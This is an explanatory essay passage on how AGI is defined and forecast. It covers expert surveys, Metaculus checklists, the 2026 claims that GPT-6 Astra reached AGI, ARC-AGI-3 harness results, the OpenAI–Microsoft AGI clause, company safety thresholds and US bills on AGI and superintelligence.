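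The order of the questions may have mattered more. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to give dates for four particular jobs and name an occupation that they expected to be among the last automated. They therefore had a job that was hard to automate in mind, while the HLMI group could think of a typical task. Requiring machines to master every task is much more demanding than it sounds. If they have a 90% chance of mastering each of ten tasks by some date, and the chances are independent, they have only a 35% chance of mastering all ten. If the HLMI group overlooked this, 2047 was their date for most tasks rather than all of them.

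In their January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues add that respondents may have pictured physical work when thinking about jobs but not tasks. Some may also have assumed, despite the instruction, that employers had to be using the machines. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in their summary of the survey, writing that full automation of labor requires economic deployment.

Respondents may also have taken "task" to mean something short and well defined, like a benchmark item, and thought that a job involves more than a list of such items. In that case the two dates are consistent, but HLMI as respondents understood it is a much lower standard than AGI.

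The dates also depended on whether the survey asked for years or probabilities. Half the respondents named the years in which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% date was 17 years away with the first format and 34 years away with the second. Grace and colleagues gave both formats equal weight. All rows in the table below except the last concern HLMI.

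| What differed | Difference in the 50% date, in years |
|---|---|
| Respondents had their undergraduate education in Asia or elsewhere | 11 |
| The survey took place in 2022 or 2023 | 13 |
| Respondents named years or gave probabilities | 17 |
| The question was about tasks or jobs | 69 |

Asking experts about jobs instead of tasks shifted their forecast date about five times as much as a year of new evidence did, even though that year included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

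### When will machines do the job of an AI researcher?

One of the four jobs was "AI researcher". AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire didn't describe the job, so respondents had to decide what it included. HLMI means doing every task, so it would cover the job under any definition. A consistent group could not expect machines to take over AI research later than they achieve HLMI.

The respondents expected this in both 2016 and 2023. The two groups' answers cannot both be right, although no individual contradicted herself, because different people answered each question.

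The answers look more sensible when the question is about a piece of AI research instead of the whole job. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2042 a machine could take a one-sentence research question, carry out a study and write a paper that a leading conference might accept. That is five years before their equivalent date for HLMI, so forecasts for tasks and jobs differ within AI research too. An AI researcher also has to choose the question, which the paper-writing task supplies, but choosing a question is itself a task, so HLMI would have to be able to do it.

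Respondents seem to have thought that work like their own was especially hard to automate. When they named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, 91 chose one in computing or mathematics, the most of any category, and 56 chose one in healthcare. They may have been right, since they know better than most people what research involves, but people also see the difficult parts of their own jobs more easily than those of other people's. About one in ten of those who saw one version of the AI researcher question skipped it, making it the most skipped question in the survey.

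However, among respondents who named years, the average date for machines to take over the job of AI researcher moved about 22 years closer between 2022 and 2023. The date for surgeons moved six years closer, and the date for truck drivers hardly moved. AI researcher was also the only one of the four jobs that respondents expected machines to take over sooner than respondents had expected in 2016.

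The order matters because automating research could speed up later progress. The median respondent gave about even odds to the argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years. If that is right, machines that could do an AI researcher's job would probably not take many more decades to learn the remaining jobs.

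### Other definitions with the same name

The 2047 date sometimes appears beside a different definition of HLMI, from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts about machines that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This definition is easier to satisfy than the later one because it requires most professions instead of every task, uses a typical human as the standard, and only requires the machine to do as well as that human, whatever the price.

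Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 50% chance of this by about 2040 to 2050. The researchers surveyed in 2016 put the harder version only a decade or two later, but the two surveys asked different people. Walsh (2017) points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that 72 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the most cited researchers in AI.

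*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that used a third definition, under which machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The machines could do this collectively, so a set of narrow systems might qualify. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses a fourth definition, in which HLMI means AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. The median forecast there was 2030, much earlier than 2047. But the forecasters were a different group answering later, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from leaving out physical work.

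### A checklist instead of a definition

Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, needs questions that a judge can settle. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, therefore replaced the definition with a list of tests. A single system has to pass all of them:

- a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to unmask it
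- building a complicated model car from instructions, with a suitable robot body
- exam questions in a wide range of subjects
- programming problems of the kind that employers set in job interviews

In October 2025 the forecasters' estimate was October 2033. A copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 shows September 2032. An easier Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), does not require a robot, and the estimate for it in October 2025 was August 2027. Changing the list of requirements therefore moved the estimate by about six years on the same site.

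A checklist lets people judge whose forecast was right, but the date a system passes it may have little to do with AGI. A system could do all of a company's AI research and still fail because it could not build the car. Another could pass all four tests without being able to do any research, since none of them requires a discovery.

### Forecasting what a panel will say

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, regularly questions a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record at forecasting. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The definition of AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

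- in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks
- it costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would agree, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

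The experts' 50% date of 2050 assumes that this happens by 2100, so it leaves out the 20% chance that it does not. An overall probability of 50% requires a conditional probability of 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. The experts' conditional probability rises from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2065, so the overall 50% date is roughly 2057. That is also the date when experts would agree that the system exists, which might be years after somebody builds it. The standard is unclear too, because a footnote describes AGI as better than "top human performance" at the vast majority of such tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

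The institute misreported a question of this type when it launched the panel in 2025. *Introducing LEAP* said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description. An expert who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would see no chance of a majority choosing it. The institute corrected the report after readers complained.

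### Dates for automating AI research

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, forecasts AI research separately from everything else. Its first milestone, the Automated Coder, is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's August update moved its forecasts slightly earlier again.

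The group's later milestones are a system as good as the best human AI researchers, followed by TED-AI, which matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The AI Futures Project expects machines to master AI research before the remaining cognitive tasks, while the researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2023 put AI research after "every task". The forecasts also come from different people at different times, so the definitions explain only part of the gap between Kokotajlo's 2028 and the survey's 2116. The disagreement about the order is still real, and the AI Futures Project's order is at least logically possible.

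### How accurate have forecasters been?

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but people have scored forecasts of things that are easier to measure. The AI Futures Project found that forecasters were about right on benchmark scores for 2025 but underestimated revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. Good short-term forecasts therefore do not show whose date for HLMI is right. Forecasters who expect the same benchmark scores next year may still disagree about how soon a system with high scores could replace a worker.

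The Forecasting Research Institute's panel may have underestimated AI progress in 2026. In the spring, its experts predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, nearly matching the forecast with more than seven months left in the year.

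Underestimates like these are some reason to expect AGI sooner than the older surveys suggest, whichever definition one uses. They do not show how much sooner, because a forecaster can underestimate progress in revenue and software and still be right that some other task will take decades. Under an "every task" definition, AGI would not arrive until AI could do that task too.

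## Has AGI already been reached?

Many expert forecasts put AGI decades away, but some people say it has already arrived. The earliest of these claims dates from 2023. The two that attracted the most attention came in September 2026, and neither included a definition of AGI.

### Four claims of arrival

In their 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that AGI had arrived because large language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. Predicting the next word of a murder mystery, for example, requires knowledge of motives and poisons as well as grammar. Musser pointed out that people are different, since someone who loses the ability to speak after brain damage may still play chess. Agüera y Arcas replied that language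 models have no clear division between language and reasoning.

This is a good argument that language models are general, but it sets no human standard.

In early 2026, Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that human-level intelligence is already here. In their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that Chen and colleagues counted success on the Turing test as evidence (quoted in New Savanna, 2026). They object that benchmarks isolate narrow abilities under controlled conditions, so high scores do not show that a system is flexible in the real world.

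That objection applies more to an exam in one subject than to the Turing test, where the interrogator can ask about anything. But a short conversation leaves out a lot of human thinking, such as what it takes to run a bakery for a month, so passing the test is weak evidence that a system can match humans on every cognitive task.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

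Brockman came closest to giving a criterion for AGI in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said the real question was whether a system could learn from its user and adapt to what the user needs. He considered it a detail whether the system stores its memories in the model or in a file of notes. He did not say how well the system would have to learn or how to test this. A fairly simple program that remembers its user's preferences already does some of this learning and adapting.

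His colleagues gave different answers. About a week earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company was not quite at AGI, though he expected it to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Its chief research officer thought it was 80% of the way there. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) takes such disagreement as evidence that AGI has not arrived, because its arrival would end the argument. But people who use different definitions could keep disagreeing about any system, however capable.

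Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted that "AGI has arrived". In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) counts this as his third such announcement. In 2024 he had discussed defining AGI as the ability to pass nearly all human exams, which he thought AI might do within five years. In March 2026 he accepted a podcast host's definition, the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, and said that AI had already met it. He added that the company would not have to stay that valuable: "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever" (quoted in Fortune). He also put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at 0%, according to R&D World.

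In September, Huang mentioned neither standard. Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He does, since Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips that trained Astra. That incentive doesn't make his claim wrong, but nobody can check it without a definition.

### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September, the AGI Society published a comparison of Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. These include Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, Wozniak's coffee test and the levels in *Levels of AGI*, along with tests of robots and self-driving cars.

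Nobody had tried many of these tests on Astra. The AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game, and it again cited earlier models for the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something its designers cannot explain. It also notes that no test of AGI is generally accepted, so even a complete set of results would not have settled whether Astra had reached AGI.

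Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluids. A stronger, unreleased model had found the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. The solution is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but a claim that Astra is AGI has to rest on what Astra itself can do.

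### Why Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Astra's most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions. Earlier in the year, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another.

The conditions used different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a harness as the software around a model that controls its tools and memory. Playing a game takes many separate requests to the model. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning between requests. OpenAI's harness keeps that reasoning and compresses it when the conversation gets long.

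Losing the reasoning is like playing chess while remembering only the current turn, with a card for notes. A player could see the board and read "attack on the left" on her card, but she would have to work out again why she had moved her knight, and the card might omit something that later mattered.

The full results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* fit this explanation. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed, and were at least 96.7% at every setting with OpenAI's harness. The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap between harnesses is at least 35 percentage points at every setting. At "high" effort, Astra scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. The run with OpenAI's harness also cost less than half as much, presumably because Astra did not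 have to keep repeating work. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model.

In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, Wu (吴, 2026) treats 62.7% as closer to the ability of the model alone and 99.9% as the ability of a whole system built to get the most out of the model. Most definitions of AGI concern the whole system. The people who set the human standard could also remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so the higher score is the fairer comparison with them. OpenAI's harness contains no strategies for the games, unlike the program that helped Claude Opus 4.6 with one of them. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which also lets ARC Prize compare companies' models on equal terms.

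With OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient for longer. People are still much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, which is more than $170 a game even if it covered all 110 private games, while ARC Prize paid its human players less than $18 a game. Astra might therefore fail to meet a definition that limits cost, such as Greenblatt's, even on games that it plays better than people.

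ARC Prize warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated the warning in September, saying "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, while a person who takes over a failing shop has to decide what success would be. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, says in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system adapts to new problems, which he thinks is only one part of intelligence.

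### Office work and professional tasks

Astra's other scores vary much more. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. Wu describes AutomationBench as closer to real office procedures and Agents' Last Exam as a test of complex professional tasks. He concludes that Astra can match or beat people when the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, but often fails when the work is long and the goal is vague. The evidence on AI research shows the same pattern.

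These two scores show that an employer could not hand such work to Astra and expect it to be done. They do not by themselves show that Astra is worse than people. A skilled office worker would also fail some of the tasks, and if she scored 35%, then 41.4% would be a good score.

Reliability is a related problem. Huxiu reports that Astra can work alone on tasks of about 12 hours if a 50% success rate is acceptable, but only on tasks of about 70 minutes if the rate has to be 80%. Many employers would want more than 80%. Huxiu also describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI system ran by itself. The shop lost $62,000 in four months. Many human owners also lose money that early, but the system also approved staff leave too freely and fell behind on the rent, which few owners forget to pay.

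### The sceptics' other grounds

Walsh was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, and he was probably right. *Humanity's First Exam* found that even the later GPT-6.2 Astra repeatedly failed about 2% of a set of questions that people find easy. These failures count against the claim that AGI has been reached only if the definition requires matching humans on every task, or nearly every one.

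Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, objects to how current systems learn. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. It would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better. That is a higher standard than matching people. A weaker version of his objection is that a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the words a language model needs. If AGI means learning as efficiently as people do, this is a serious problem for the claim that it has been reached. Astra did learn new games in fewer moves than people, but only after an enormous amount of training, and Chollet's formula would give it less credit because of the knowledge it brought to the games.

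Goertzel has tried Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. He also thinks it lacks a creative spark. Most people could not meet a standard set by an accomplished AI researcher, so his complaint is stronger against claims of expert-level AGI than against claims that AI matches typical adults. His first point also became less true of AI in general in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which no one had managed before. A week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof in about 2035, according to a comment by Yudkowsky in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

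Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, denies that the proof means AGI has arrived, because an AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide it for months. This is too strict as a general rule, because no human had proved the hypothesis alone either. A system could need help with it and still match the best mathematicians. But the proof is poor evidence that Claude could have chosen the approach by itself, which full automation of research would require.

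Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, looks for signs of AGI in the bond market. His rule of thumb is that each percentage point of extra economic growth should add about one point to real interest rates, so rates should jump if investors expect AI to transform the economy. Roytburg reports that Astra's release barely moved them. However, this is evidence about what investors expect. A system could match people at every cognitive task years before it changed the economy if businesses were slow to use it or could not get enough chips.

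### Ten tasks and a bet

The most specific of the sceptics' tests comes from a bet that Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed on ten tasks and wrote that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Brundage expects AI to reach eight by the end of 2027. If it does, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it doesn't, Brundage will give $20,000.

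They describe four of the tasks as ones we might expect of ordinary adults, such as following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh. Two require expert ability, such as writing a persuasive legal brief without inventing any cases. The remaining four would push the limits of the most capable people, and include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery with little or no human help. Under the bet, ten entirely separate systems would not count, but developers may adapt a system to each task at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel of judges decides the outcome.

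This test is better than most because it sets a pass mark, limits and a date in advance. But only six of the tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts, so a system has to pass at least two of the four hardest tasks. A system that could do everything an ordinary lawyer, programmer and filmgoer can do would fail with a score of six.

Marcus credits Astra with only one or two of the ten tasks, according to *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived*, an unsigned web summary. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that Astra could pass one of them, learning a new video game within hours. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably be a great discovery by anyone's standard, but Alpöge was too closely involved for it to count.

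### Do the goalposts keep moving?

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of changing the test whenever a machine passes it, a habit known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is usually quoted as saying that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". In the standard example, many people thought chess required real intelligence until Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, when critics dismissed the machine's play as brute force.

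It is sometimes reasonable to drop a test of general intelligence after a machine passes it. People had expected a machine that could beat Kasparov at chess to be intelligent in other ways too. Deep Blue showed that it didn't have to be, so chess stopped being a good test of general intelligence. But it would be unreasonable to reject a test only because a machine had passed it, without saying what the test had failed to measure.

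In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester accuses Marcus of raising the standard for AGI. It points out that he helped write *A Definition of AGI*, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard, but answered Huang with the ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The complaint about difficulty is fair, but the tasks come from a bet made ten months before the definition, so Marcus went back to an earlier standard rather than inventing a harder one after Astra came out.

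Forrester prefers its own definition, published in August 2025, and says that Astra meets it. The first of its four stages, "competent AGI", requires a system to act effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". Forrester deserves credit for writing this down in advance, but a system that works in one domain under close supervision has little agency and is not general in the usual sense. Forrester also concedes that Astra loses what it learns during a session when the session ends.

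People can also change the definition of AGI to make it easier for a machine to qualify. Since 2024, Huang has used two definitions and then none. By contrast, the definition in OpenAI's Charter has stayed the same since 2018, and ARC Prize gave its warning before any model had done well on the games, so neither organization can have changed its standard to exclude Astra.

In June 2026, Irving offered a more charitable explanation of the disagreement. He compared approaching AGI to driving to a region whose borders blur as you get closer. From far away, all the passengers agree on the direction. Near the edge, one may say they have arrived while another says they have an hour to go, though neither has changed her mind about where the region is. The comparison fits "AGI" well when the term is used loosely, but a definition with a written standard is much more precise, so it is possible to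 say whether current models meet it.

### Five definitions applied to current models

The strongest public models in early December 2026 include GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, both newer than the model Brockman and Huang were talking about. Three of the verdicts in the table need explanation.

To decide whether a system is a minimal AGI, Legg wants testers to search for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. They have already found some, so current systems don't qualify. The standard may seem harsh, because people also make mistakes on easy questions, but it only counts tasks that people can typically do.

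Whether current AI meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter depends on which samples of work one trusts, since the best models do much better on GDPval's short tasks than on work that is closer to a whole job. The definition also includes physical work, which makes it harder to meet.

The evidence is changing fastest for AI research. Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts on small problems with a clear score. The verdict in the last row depends on the less well-defined parts of AI research and on the requirement to match top experts in nearly every other field.

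| Definition | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: open-ended use of language, including for tasks outside the model's training | Met | Chatbots can attempt almost any question, and the definition does not say how well they must answer |
| Legg's minimal AGI: every cognitive task that people can typically do | Not met | GPT-6.2 Astra repeatedly fails some questions that people find easy |
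| ARC Prize: acquiring any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can | Untested | GPT-6 Astra learned small games in fewer moves than people, but nobody has run a comparable test on skills that take people years to learn |
| OpenAI's Charter: highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Not met | Claude Fable 5.2 matches professionals on 41.3% of freelance projects, and no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee |
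| TED-AI: better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including AI research | Not met | METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and people still choose the direction of research at the leading companies |

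## What depends on the definition in contracts, company policies and law?

For several years, Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake in the definition of AGI. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft would lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI had built AGI, so the two companies had to agree on what AGI was, or at least on who would decide.

### The clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft

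Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and had committed $13 billion by early 2023, according to Huxiu. This gave OpenAI money for computing, and in return Microsoft got an exclusive licence to sell products based on OpenAI's models and a share of OpenAI's revenue. But if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI, Microsoft would have no rights to any technology developed after that.

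The clause followed from OpenAI's mission to make AGI benefit everyone. Investors could make a limited profit from earlier systems, but OpenAI considered AGI too important for one company to own. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI offered to license only "pre-AGI technologies" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

This was risky to put in a contract. The Charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" is vague, and OpenAI's board would have applied it even though OpenAI stood to gain. If Microsoft had disagreed with the board, a court might have had to decide whether a computer program outperformed humans at most jobs. A contract can use an odd definition without much trouble, but it needs either a judge both sides trust or a measure so clear that nobody has to judge. OpenAI and Microsoft first tried using a measure and then tried using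 a judge.

Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, which said the companies had agreed in 2023 to define AGI by profit. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

The $100 billion profit test does not work as a definition of general intelligence. A company could make that much from a narrow product, and a system that matched people at everything could make very little if competitors sold equally good ones at cost. The test makes more sense as a contract term, because investors' returns were capped and it protected Microsoft's rights until OpenAI could pay those returns in full. But it was less objective than it looks, because OpenAI did not need to have made the money already. Somebody would have had to forecast its profits, and OpenAI would have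 wanted a high forecast while Microsoft would have wanted a low one.

In October 2025 OpenAI restructured, and Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the company. Under the new terms, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Verification would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. Microsoft's licence to the models and products would run until 2032 either way, so Microsoft would lose less from a verified claim than under the earlier terms.

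Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue was 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year, each year that the panel took to be convinced would have been worth $10 billion to Microsoft. Independent experts would have had no stake in the answer, but they would still have needed a definition to apply. In February 2026 the companies said jointly that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

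Two months later, in April, they abandoned both. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would still run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this wording that the AGI clause no longer applies, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) agrees. Greg Brockman confirmed this in September, telling reporters that the term AGI was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement.

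He said so at the launch where he welcomed them to the AGI era. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have sent the question to the expert panel, but under the April terms it had no effect on Microsoft's rights, because the companies had replaced the AGI condition with dates, such as 2032, that don't require a panel to verify.

### Thresholds for AI research

Knowing whether a model counts as AGI would do little to help a company decide whether the model is safe to release. A model that couldn't remember what users told it would not match humans on every cognitive task, but it could still help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have therefore published safety policies based on particular abilities, including hacking, help with weapons, and AI research. When a model reaches a threshold for one of these abilities, the company has to protect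 the model better.

The companies revise these policies often. At the end of 2025, they set the following thresholds for AI research.

| Policy | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The model can fully automate the work of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | AI makes two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year |
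| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or it makes a new generation of models possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | The model has substantially accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that is trying to improve AI, at a similar cost |

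None of these thresholds uses a typical adult as the human standard. Anthropic's lower threshold uses its own junior staff, who are probably better than the median researcher elsewhere. OpenAI's lower threshold requires the model only to be as useful as a good assistant, not to replace anyone. Google DeepMind's higher threshold uses a team instead of an individual.

The consequences of reaching a threshold also differ. When a model reached Anthropic's lower threshold, the company had to protect it better against theft and argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Google DeepMind mainly required better security at its thresholds. OpenAI required better security at its lower threshold, and at its higher one promised to halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

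A safety policy needs a test that warns of danger before any harm is done, and such a test is hard to design for AI research. The companies use practice problems, such as reproducing a published paper or a change that an engineer made to the company's code. A model can do well on these and still be unable to choose a research question. A company can instead measure the pace of research, but this detects an acceleration only after it has started.

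OpenAI judged in August 2025 that GPT-5 had not reached its lower threshold, and in February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models could not automate research. Both companies have since replaced those models. The "research intern" that OpenAI announced in September 2026 sounds fairly close to the assistant in its lower threshold, although the threshold specifies a mid-career engineer. In October, Google DeepMind found that its progress had not sped up significantly, which would put it below its own lower threshold.

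METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This finding is harder to fit into the table. Google DeepMind gives a doubling as its example of a substantial acceleration. A doubling is also close to Anthropic's higher threshold, although that threshold used an earlier period for comparison. An AI system could therefore reach the higher threshold while still unable to do a junior researcher's whole job. The thresholds are ordered on the assumption that this won't happen.

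Another objection is that each company writes its own policy, applies it to its own models and can change it. OpenAI's framework let the company relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar safeguards. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who wants Congress to set the rules instead, said that relying on voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry" (quoted in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)).

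The usual defence is that the companies know most about their models and can quickly replace a test that stops being useful. Sarma and colleagues recommend that the companies start monitoring, in a standard format, how much of their research AI does, so that they could share the results if governments or competitors needed to coordinate. Shared results would help outsiders check a claim that a model was below a threshold, but would not stop a company from moving the threshold.

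### A defence law that leaves AGI undefined

Laws can use a disputed term if little depends on its definition. In 2020, Congress defined "artificial intelligence" as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, although the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* notes that no definition is widely agreed on.

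Section 1535 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, uses the term "artificial general intelligence" four times without defining it (reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). The section required the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials by April 2026. The committee must develop a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including ones that "approach or achieve" AGI. It must also study whether America's adversaries are pursuing AGI and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

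A bill that Senator Mike Rounds had introduced in July 2025 for a very similar committee did define AGI. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025) defines it as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow AI. The word "potential" makes the definition easy to satisfy, since many people would say existing chatbots have the potential to match humans at most tasks.

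The enacted version left out the definition and called the panel the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" instead of the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) uses IBM's description of AGI as able to match or exceed people "across any task". That is a much higher standard than Rounds's "most cognitive tasks".

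The lack of a definition probably does little harm. The section does not punish anyone for building AGI or require anyone to stop, so no company needs to know whether its system qualifies. The committee can choose a definition itself, or plan for several kinds of advanced systems without deciding which are AGI.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Definitions matter much more in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, under which violators could get up to 20 years in prison and companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty". Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it later that month. Congress has not passed it, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass, although several employees of AI companies have endorsed it.

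Sanders and Casar's bill to ban artificial superintelligence defines the term in two ways. One definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The other compares systems with people, and its wording changed within three weeks. The sponsors' first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, referred to systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". In the bill as introduced, a system must outperform humans in most domains or tasks to meet this definition, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

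The first version would have banned AGI by most definitions. It might also have banned some existing chatbots, which match many people at a broad range of tasks. The newer version is narrower but still sets a much lower standard for superintelligence than Bostrom or *Levels of AGI*. Beating humans at most tasks is closer to OpenAI's definition of AGI.

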